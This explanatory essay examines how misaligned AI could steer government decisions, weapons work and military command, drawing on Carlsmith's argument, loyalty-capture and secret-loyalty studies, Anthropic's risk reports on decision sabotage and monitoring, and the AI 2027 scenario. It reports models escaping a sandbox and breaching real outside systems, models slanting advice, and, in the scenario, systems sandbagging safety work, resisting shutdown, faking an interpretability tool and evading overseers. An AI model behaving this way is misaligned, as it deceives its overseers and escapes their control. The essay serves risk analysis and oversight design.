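# How misaligned AI systems could gain control of government decisions, military command and weapons development

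## What it means for an AI system to gain a lever of power

An AI system gains a lever of power when it gets into a position to change what a state, an army or a large organisation does. The position need not carry formal authority. For example, a government minister might receive two hundred reports a week and have time to read ten, which an AI assistant picks. The minister still asks questions and signs every decision, but a report the minister never sees cannot change the minister's mind. Whatever shapes the assistant's choices therefore also shapes, to some degree, what the ministry does.

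Software of this sort is a decision support system, which gathers information and recommends options while a person formally decides. Its affordances are what it is able to do in its setting, such as opening files, ranking documents or messaging another department, and they are separate from what it is permitted to do. An official might let the assistant rank documents freely but require a person to approve each message before it goes out, which engineers call having a human in the loop. A system can also have affordances that nobody planned. *Loss of control*, a 2026 overview from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a test of Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic was still developing. The model was instructed to get out of a restricted computing environment and email a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites,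 which nobody had asked for. The escape is evidence of the model's ability, while the posting is evidence of its propensity, or tendency to act in a certain way.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals or follows tendencies that its developers and operators did not intend. This definition includes trivial cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The definition also includes tendencies that involve no plan. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, measured one in business advice. They asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut spending on items such as a research programme. The models saw a document stating that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast cleared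 that target by $40,000, and in the other half it fell $30,000 short. So and Imas told each model to be objective and that it reported to either the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

When the forecast fell short, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, against 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. That gap is small and statistically borderline. A follow-up on four of the models gives firmer evidence. The shift was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. Five of the eight models showed the effect clearly and three did not. Most were small or ageing for 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. They do show that a model's advice can favour someone's private interest without any instruction to do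 so.

### Four conditions

An AI system that gives biased budget advice is a nuisance, but it can gain lasting influence over a state only if four conditions hold together: it has a goal or tendency that influence would serve, it has access to a lever of power, it is capable enough to use that lever, and people fail to notice or correct its behavior in time.

Many misaligned systems have no use for influence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The harm could be serious, but the system does not try to keep its position or gain more control, and engineers can fix it once they notice the outage. A system's access matters as much as its goals. An assistant that only corrects the spelling in a minister's letters has little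 influence over decisions, whatever its goals, but one that chooses what the minister reads has a great deal if it can tell which reports would change a decision. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output and miss what it does not flag, makes such influence easier. A model commits decision sabotage when it deliberately shapes the information reaching decision-makers so that their decisions serve its own ends.

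Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will cause incidents of growing severity, that people will contain them, and that each incident will bring recalls, new laws and better practice. He also lists ways this correction could fail. Capabilities may rise faster than institutions can learn. Safer systems may cost more, which puts careful operators at a disadvantage. A system with long-term goals may behave well for years because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk of detection. If correction fails permanently, the result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system.

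### Why many different goals would make influence useful

Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing the goals in line by line. 80,000 Hours describes two ways in which the resulting goals can differ from what developers intended. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal target without achieving its purpose. For example, some models told to win at chess hacked the program to make it declare checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to pursue something that merely coincided with success in training. One system learned to run a video game course that always had a coin along the route, and when researchers moved the coin, the system kept veering off to follow it.

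Neither failure involves ambition, but either could lead a system to seek power through instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. Following work by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, Carlsmith lists staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. A minister's AI assistant might have ended up with the goal of earning high ratings from the minister, keeping spending down or seeing its own forecasts come true. Staying in service, avoiding retraining and influencing what the minister learns would help it achieve any of these goals.

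Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built this idea into a six-step argument about the period up to 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold. He now works at Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would let them do. He put this at 65%.
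2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%), since so much useful work requires planning. His main doubt was that collections of narrow systems might do the same work.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and still look attractive to deploy (40%). Training selects for good measured behaviour and does not set objectives directly. On the other hand, selecting hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way.
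4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage (65%). Carlsmith expected warnings first, but also some reckless operators.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures (95%).

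Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable from the start, because high and low guesses for the premises moved the total between roughly 1% and 40%. They are best read as a record of what one careful writer thought before current models existed. The 65% for the first premise is the most out of date, and 80,000 Hours, writing in 2026, expects powerful systems sooner than it once did.

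Lasting AI control of one ministry or one army would also be a much smaller event than the end of human control everywhere. It does not require the last two premises or a trillion dollars of damage. It depends mainly on the third premise, about how hard it is to build capable systems that do not seek power, and on the part of the fourth that says someone will deploy systems that seek it.

Thorstad objects that agents will not necessarily pursue power just because it is useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The usefulness of power gives agents some reason to want it, but the argument for catastrophe requires them to want it enough to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would. He adds that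 language models understand morality rather well. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to answer an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He treats a position as a set of options, each a probability distribution over outcomes, and assumes that an agent takes the option that scores highest by its own goals. If one position offers every option that another does and more, its best option is at least as good, whatever the agent's goals, because adding options cannot lower the maximum. So there is some truth in instrumental convergence.

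With most real positions, however, neither includes all the powers of the other. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A push lets it raise one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that values a single outcome prefers the push, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11% with the veto. An agent that only wants to avoid a single outcome prefers the veto, which rules it out, while the push leaves it an 8% chance. We therefore can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts behaviour best where near-absolute power is within reach, and may predict rather little where even the most powerful agents face rivals and risks.

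Governments are crowded in this way, so the reply is a weaker defense than it may seem. Carlsmith has moved in the same direction, writing in a later essay that he had left instrumental convergence too vague and that some incentive to seek power is not enough. One has to compare the system's best way of going rogue with its best alternative. That comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, what the system would have to do along the way, and how good the alternative already is.

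On that accounting, a weak motive could be enough for an AI system to seek a small lever of power, even though it gains less than it would from world conquest. Robbing a bank is conspicuous and breaks rules the robber may care about, whereas leaving out one of ten reports meant for a minister takes almost no effort and looks like ordinary judgement. Moral understanding is not much of a guarantee against this, since a model that can state the right principle may still give advice that violates it. In a reasoning trace printed by So and Imas, a model calculates that ending the research programme would secure the bonus and writes that the bonus should not be the main driver. It then recommends ending the programme, for other stated reasons. So and Imas caution that the trace does not establish why the model's reasoning and recommendation differ.

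The remaining question is what actual AI systems are inclined to do. According to 80,000 Hours, the evaluation group METR noted in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of AI systems trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power, though some companies watch for such behavior. METR wrote this two months before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

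### Error, misuse and secret loyalty

Suppose an inquiry finds that the assistant left out nearly every report critical of one weapons contract. Misalignment is only one possible cause, and the right remedy depends on the actual cause.

The assistant may have made an honest error, perhaps because the critical reports arrived as scanned pages that it read badly. Carlsmith's example is a system built to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudges a share price. Its behaviour is unintended, but it has the right objective and fails for lack of competence. Misaligned behaviour is typically unintended and competent, though Carlsmith admits that the line is not always easy to draw. One test is to give the assistant clean text and see whether the omissions stop. A stronger test keeps the reports the same and changes only who gains from leaving them out, much as So and Imas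 did with the bonus, since reading errors should not depend on who benefits.

Alternatively, a person may have told the assistant to bury the reports. This is misuse, because the system did what its operator wanted, and aligning it better with that operator would make matters worse. Instructions, settings and access records can provide evidence of misuse, as long as the culprit could not alter them. A coup in which officers use AI-run forces is also misuse, and the defence against it is to limit what any one person can order.

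A secret loyalty is harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe a model with a secret loyalty as one that covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Somebody built the loyalty in, so the ministry's records would contain no incriminating order. In their experiments, black-box tests mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data could find it. In what So and Imas call "loyalty capture", nobody plants the bias, and it depends on whom the model reports to. Moving the model to a new department would help to distinguish the two, because a planted loyalty should keep favouring the same patron while a captured one should shift to the new boss.

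The case for misalignment grows as these explanations fail. The omissions continue even with clean text, and investigators find no order to omit anything and no tampering with the training data. Ruling out other causes is weak evidence on its own, because investigators can miss things. The evidence would be stronger if the omissions recurred under different operators, appeared when the system stood to gain something, such as a higher score or its own continued use, and faded when it did not.

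### Advice, weapons and command

Carlsmith lists ways that misaligned systems might gain power, including exerting social influence, developing technology and controlling automated infrastructure. Inside a state, these correspond roughly to advising leaders, designing weapons and commanding forces.

Advice is the easiest lever of power for an AI system to gain, because governments adopt these systems to read and summarise. A system can use its advice to influence decisions while leaving little evidence. But a person still has to judge the advice each time. A suspicious minister can ask for the reports the system left out or consult a second adviser, though a second opinion from the same model adds little.

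An AI system that develops weapons affects which weapons exist and who understands them. A guidance system or warhead component stays in the arsenal even after operators switch off the AI system that designed it. If the engineers could not fully follow the design, they may need that system, or its successor, to maintain the weapon and check whether it is safe. Weapons development is slow and hard to hide. Carlsmith points out that some kinds of research need laboratories, workers, physical experiments and a lot of time, all of which give people chances to inspect the work.

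An AI system has direct command when it sends orders to drones or other machines itself. It is then part of command and control, which is the people, rules and equipment through which orders reach armed forces and take effect. Carlsmith expects automated infrastructure, including weapons, to be much easier for a misaligned system to control than anything that depends on human labour. A soldier can question, refuse or report a strange order, and that check is lost when a drone accepts any properly authenticated order. The time for correction may also shrink from weeks to seconds. Whether a person must approve each order, and has enough time to judge it, therefore matters more here than it does for a briefing or a blueprint.

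## Anthropic's risk reports on AI advice inside governments

Anthropic supplies its Claude models to governments, and since 2025 it has published its own assessments of whether a misaligned model could use that position to steer government decisions. Anthropic's pilot report (October 2025) was mainly about Claude Opus 4. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, and another *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system the company calls Model 2.

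The pilot and the two Risk Reports are organised around eight or nine "pathways", or ways a model's misbehaviour could help cause a later catastrophe without being one itself. Most concern what a model might do inside Anthropic, such as spoiling safety research or planting weaknesses in code. The last on each list is decision sabotage within major governments, which Anthropic renamed "undermining decisions" in August.

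### What the model would do

In Anthropic's account of decision sabotage, a model distorts decisions about important government actions, and its aim may be to expand what it is able to do or to serve some other interest of its own. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example is considering whether to let the minister's assistant message other departments without approval. An assistant inclined towards wider access might put a favourable cost study at the top of the pile, cut the security office's objection to one line and leave out a report on a failed trial elsewhere. The minister then grants the permission for reasons that look sound.

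One such briefing would seldom be enough, because ministers also talk to colleagues, read newspapers and hear from people who want the opposite. Anthropic therefore expects that the model would have to choose strategically what to show decision-makers and their advisers across many interactions, without being obvious enough to raise concern. In the pilot, the company had set a stricter condition, that the model would have to do this at nearly every applicable opportunity.

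Anthropic rates each pathway on how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It rates decision sabotage as high frequency and moderate complexity. It rates planting a backdoor, a hidden weakness in software that a later model could exploit, as low frequency and high complexity.

Under this scheme, frequent attempts to slant advice are less worrying, because a handful of clearly detected ones could lead Anthropic to withdraw the model, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. A model that slanted its advice in many unrelated situations would also need a fairly consistent goal, which the company thinks its tests would probably have found.

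This reasoning is weaker when a decision depends on one briefing. A head of government with twenty minutes to respond to a reported missile launch may read a single summary, and an omission from it could matter more than a year of slanted memos. In the pilot report, Anthropic conceded that its evidence gives less reassurance about harm from one-off actions, but it rated the government pathway on the assumption that the model would need to act often.

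Anthropic places most of the total risk inside AI companies, because developers tend to give their own models the most powerful affordances first, large amounts of computing power are available there, and a model could influence the development of its successors. Governments come next. In February, Anthropic attributed to them a large majority of the risk that does not come from use at frontier AI developers. In the pilot report, it had ranked governments behind only itself and ahead of rival developers, because it considered a model most likely to have powerful affordances readily available at Anthropic or in a major government. These rankings are qualitative judgements. The pilot report was written without agreement on a precise probability or a confident ranking of the individual pathways by expected harm.

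### Three mitigating factors

Anthropic gives three reasons why it thinks decision sabotage is unlikely and grades how reassuring each one is. It lowered two of the grades between October and February.

| | October 2025 (Opus 4) | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| No consistent propensity | Strong | Strong |
| Restricted affordances | Strong | Moderate |
| Monitoring | Moderate | Weak |

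Both reports give the same explanation under monitoring, word for word, so Anthropic lowered the grade without a new argument. On affordances, Anthropic first stated that official caution will prevent the necessary adoption, then that it likely will. The February case therefore rests mostly on propensity, which Anthropic considers largely sufficient to rule out the risk.

Most of the evidence on whether Claude models are inclined towards sabotage comes from outside government. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, which nearly duplicates the sabotage chapter of the February report. Earlier Claude models had been widely used, sometimes for high-stakes work, without showing warning signs of a consistent hidden goal, and Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor in training and ability. Its training tasks also seemed too narrow to reward power-seeking. To check this,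 Anthropic had Opus 4.5 read the code for each training environment and score from 0 to 100 how far it might encourage broad ambitions or the pursuit of influence. No environment scored above 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned tended to misbehave erratically or confess when pressed. Simulated scenarios, some inspection of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use revealed no dangerous coherent goal in Opus 4.6.

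This is reasonable evidence that the model does not scheme everywhere. One weakness is that a Claude model graded another Claude model's training and might share its blind spots. Anthropic also admits that a misaligned model could in principle hide its misalignment for many months, though it thinks this very unlikely without intermediate failures that would have given warning.

For government work, Anthropic relied on what it calls "a few very lightweight assessments". Based on these, it does not expect the model's propensities to change in important ways when the model manages information for officials.

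Anthropic distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which guide a model across many kinds of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a few, and concedes that its case against the latter is weaker. It still counts the need for frequent misbehaviour as a protection, because the model would have to misbehave in many contexts. But two hundred briefings in one ministry may amount to a single context. If something common to all of them triggered the misalignment, such as a classification marking or the name of a weapons programme, the model could slant every briefing and still behave well in Anthropic's tests.

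Anthropic itself raises one version of this problem, in which an adversary plants a trigger in the model's behaviour. The company sees too little of government use to test for such a trigger in realistic conditions. It knows of no successful attack of this kind and thinks one is unlikely to work. A planted trigger would be human misuse, similar to the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built, but the resulting briefings could look just like those of a misaligned model.

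There is also some evidence that current models will act covertly to influence later decisions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested frontier models as agents in high-stakes simulations and observed them secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes. Mislabelling resembles decision sabotage because the model changes an outcome by corrupting information that someone else will rely on. The scenarios were contrived, so we can't infer from them how often a deployed model would do the same.

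### The test of Claude Gov

Anthropic also ran a light assessment of the model it had adapted for officials. In February 2026 the main Claude Gov model was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a little extra training to make it refuse less often in classified settings, many of which involve national security. Anthropic put it through an automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model probes the model in simulated situations.

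Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had meant to allow. Measures of deception and sabotage barely changed. Several measures of character worsened slightly but stayed within the range of earlier models. Claude Gov also mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic attributes this to Claude Gov refusing less, because models often mention testing when they refuse. Anthropic concluded that it had no specific concern about sabotage.

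The rise in cooperation matters mainly for misuse by officials. The result is mildly reassuring about misalignment, but Anthropic looked only at behaviour, used a simpler setup than in its main audits, and assumed that its earlier findings about Sonnet 4.5 carried over. An audit of simulated conversations can catch a model that lies to its user, but is less suited to catching one that says only true things and selects them to slant its advice over several months. A model competent at sabotaging decisions would probably work this way.

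### When government reliance would void the argument

Anthropic argues that AI models have restricted affordances in government because governments, especially legislatures, are slow to adopt new technology, and because models lacked a public reputation for high reliability at the time of writing. Both conditions could change even if the model stays the same.

The company therefore lists the circumstances in which its conclusion might no longer apply. One of its assumptions is that "No major world government relies heavily on a Claude model" to the point where the model could sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic says it would question this assumption if it found good evidence that "any LLM-based system is being used in such a way" by a major government that also uses Claude. An LLM is a large language model, the type of AI behind Claude and its competitors, so heavy reliance on a competitor's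 model would also call the assumption into question. The pilot report had almost the same condition.

If the condition were met, nobody could rely on the February assessment without investigating further, though this would not prove that decision sabotage was happening or even likely. A direct test of whether the argument still holds is therefore how far American commanders relied on Maven and on AI-written intelligence reports in the 2026 Iran war.

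Anthropic would also doubt its conclusion if a new model were deployed in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. This condition is poorly suited to classified work, where a programme could easily fall below that number and secrecy might stop Anthropic from finding out.

### Who would notice two hundred slanted briefings

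Anthropic's automatic monitors do not cover use outside the company. It relies on government officials, who might notice problems in the model's visible reasoning or see "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". Anthropic thinks officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing such signs, but rates this protection as weak.

An example with invented numbers shows what that chance depends on. Suppose a model slants 200 briefings, and each has an independent 1% chance of being noticed. The chance that all 200 go unnoticed is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that someone notices at least one is about 87%. This is the reasoning behind treating high frequency as a protection. However, one slanted briefing may look like an ordinary mistake. If officials suspect a pattern only after noticing three, the chance that they suspect one drops to about 32%.

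The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is an 80% chance that none of the readers can see the slant, perhaps because none of them has the original documents or because they all check the summaries with the same AI model. In the other 20% of cases, there is a 5% chance that someone notices the slant in any given briefing. The average for a single briefing is still 1%, but the chance that anyone notices the slant in at least one of the 200 is now only about 20%. If the readers are so alike that either all of them would notice or none would, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single briefing.

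This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many supposedly separate parts at once. Adding more readers of the same sort does little to prevent it. A ministry would do better to give some readers the source documents and either a different model or no model.

It could also examine the briefings together. Suppose an even-handed assistant would leave critical reports out of half its briefings, while the ministry's assistant leaves them out of 120 of 200. Any one omission is easy to defend, but an even-handed assistant would omit the reports from 120 or more briefings by chance only about 0.3% of the time. So and Imas found their bonus effect in much the same way, by comparing many recommendations. The method needs complete logs and a sound estimate of what a fair assistant would have left out, which is likely to be harder to get than the logs.

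### The August 2026 breakdown

In August, Anthropic set out a more formal argument. It defined risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations, after accounting for the harm people prevent. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* and mostly likes it.

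The definition covers hidden reasoning behind a briefing that looks harmless. It leaves out honest mistakes, which Anthropic had in February included among the possible causes of sabotage. The August assessment therefore separates misalignment more clearly from other causes, but covers less of what could go wrong in a ministry.

Anthropic then divides the risk from its eight pathways into three parts:

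- known misalignment, of a kind and size that the company has reason to think its models have;
- unknown severe pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs;
- unknown severe context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

Each part is the product of three quantities:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

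Anthropic considers known misalignment highly probable because it has seen examples, but expects little catastrophic harm from these cases. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment, though with less confidence. To address risks that the sum leaves out, Anthropic also claims that the eight pathways are a sufficient guide to the rest of the risk and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

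For most threats from use inside the company, Anthropic claims that people are likely to mitigate any catastrophic harm. For external use, which includes use in government ministries, it claims only that they are somewhat likely to. It adds that such harm is less likely to arise from external use in the first place, but this again depends on how much governments let the models do.

Nearly all of the August argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic bases this claim on its judgment that the models are poor at reasoning outside readable text, keeping revealing points out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and picking the right moments to misbehave.

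A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this claim matters so much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that tests would expose such a goal nine times in ten. A clean result then reduces the chance to about 1%. If the model can hide the goal so well that tests would expose it only two times in ten, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

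He thinks the claim is probably true for now but is unimpressed by the test evidence, because a model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test. He adds that the context in "context-dependent" could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

Decision sabotage may not require much covert ability. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform in safety research without reasoning about it, if the incentive and the method were both obvious, which would leave monitors nothing to find. Dropping a report from a reading list could be just as simple. However, Anthropic rates decision sabotage as more complex, because the model would have to keep choosing well across many meetings and readers, and monitors might notice the extra planning.

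### Why the rating rose to "low"

In February, Anthropic called the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". It reasoned that its August claims also implied a very low risk from the eight pathways, but rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. So the higher rating reflects less confidence in the argument and does not mean that Anthropic had caught a model trying to influence a government.

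Two weeks before the Axios report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own security testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these and a fourth. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real outside organisation's systems during an exercise. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on the open internet, so the incidents are fairly weak evidence of bad goals.

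The incidents are better evidence about detection. Anthropic found the first three by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth incident only in August. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic did not know about it when it rated Opus 4.6 in February. Mowshowitz notes that the review began only after the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and he asks whether Anthropic can be so sure it would notice serious misbehaviour. A slanted briefing is harder for officials to detect, because an omission leaves a less obvious trace than a connection to someone else's server.

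Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a further case, which misconfiguration does not explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately enabled internet access for its tests of Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August, but Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report that month.

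### METR's review

METR accepted the new rating but little of the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

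The disagreement matters more for future models than for those of July 2026. If a model has no inclination to sabotage decisions, a more capable successor with similar training may be safe too, but if it only lacks the ability, every improvement removes some of the protection. To slant advice well, a model must know which reports would change a decision and keep track of an aim over many briefings, and a ministry wants a good assistant to do both.

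Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact or veto what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect any conclusion. METR had more information for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material. METR (2026) had similar access when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March. In November, METR used extensive non-public data to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from automated research, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

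Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that certain AI systems will not carry out sabotage with irreversible effects on the odds of a global catastrophe. The recommendation applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out such sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rely on the systems' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add code review, monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive or manipulate. In February, Anthropic judged that some of its own models had reached the threshold for this recommendation and that its argument was strong enough.

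Anthropic expects the recommendation to matter first in AI companies and later in governments. A developer can test how a model tends to behave before handing it over. Once a ministry is using the model, officials decide which files it can open, which actions need approval and who may read the logs, so the developer needs their help to make the rest of the argument.

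## The AI 2027 scenario and the theory of gradual disempowerment

Anthropic's risk reports examine one pathway at a time, but an AI system would need several kinds of power to control a state. Two works from early 2025 give rival accounts of how AI systems could acquire them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a misaligned system does so deliberately. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without any system plotting to take it.

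### The race ending

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in April 2025 after running about 25 tabletop exercises. The story splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending, which the authors found most plausible, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

The AI 2027 scenario begins with a business decision by OpenBrain, an AI company, to use its AI systems for AI research and keep the best ones in-house. By June 2027, it is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. Managers start asking a model called Agent-3 for advice on strategy and on dealing with the government, and they become less sceptical as its short-term advice turns out well. By September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, are doing research that the staff can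 barely follow. China has already stolen an earlier model, so OpenBrain also puts Agent-4, its best hacker, in charge of cybersecurity, including the security of the computers Agent-4 runs on.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. Its goals are roughly to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, which suggests it had been sabotaging those tasks. Probes of its internal workings also detect thoughts of deception, but the probes are known to give false alarms.

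A whistleblower leaks these findings. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4, but it votes 6–4 to continue using it. The evidence is inconclusive, DeepCent is two months behind, and the committee's members stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

The vote leaves Agent-4 free to design its successor, Agent-5, which it builds to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain has older models supervise Agent-5, but they are either outclassed by it or colluding with it. Agent-5 then sabotages the committee's decisions, partly by building a fake tool for reading models' thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. This reassures the company, which gives Agent-5 more autonomy in defence research, cyberattacks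 and lobbying. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns them down.

In AI 2027, cabinet members, powerful members of Congress and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5 in December 2027, and most come to depend on it. Agent-5 slants its advice and arranges favours between politicians. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving it hypnotic powers of persuasion, and argues that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it tells officials what many of them already want to believe.

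The military build-up follows in 2028. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons, and they agree to take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort. China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries, but the two misaligned systems have designed it to serve themselves. Governments let it expand into areas where people live, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

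Until that last step, the system takes very little by force. Managers, committee members, a president, commanders and two governments hand over influence one decision at a time, each for a reason that looks sound. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still formally needs human permission for high-level decisions, but this is of little use because Agent-5 supplies nearly everything the humans would use to judge its requests. A committee with its own researchers and a model unrelated to Agent-4 would have had a better chance of judging them properly.

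### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. Several dozen outside researchers join the project and question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research. The copies tell contradictory lies, which is enough for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

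Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. It speeds up research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can see it plotting. The researchers read its reasoning and try many training methods until they produce a successor that has the intended goals. OpenBrain loses its technical lead because of the delay, so the President uses emergency powers to merge rival companies' computing power into the project.

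After that, the two endings look similar from outside. The President asks an AI for geopolitical advice, factories produce military robots, and AI systems negotiate the treaty with China. AI systems also write most of the safety case for the superintelligent Safer-4. People give AI systems nearly all the same powers in both endings. The endings differ in the AI's goals and in whether anyone could detect a bad goal while they could still act on it.

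A small group of people also holds control over the AI. The committee, now 10 to 20 technology executives and officials, decides what the superintelligence may do. In the story, they use this power fairly well, though some fantasise about taking over the world. Doing so with obedient AI would be misuse rather than misalignment. AI 2027 calls the slowdown choice better than the race choice but does not recommend either branch as a plan.

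### How seriously to take the dates

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is unlikely to come true as written. Its race ending requires at least eight major human decisions to favor the AI. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all eight would is about 17%. However, the decisions are far from independent, because rivalry with China drives most of them and the same AI system advises on the later ones. Some could also go differently without changing the outcome. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had aimed to make it as plausible as that level of detail allowed. He thinks specific hypotheses are useful even when any one of them is improbable.

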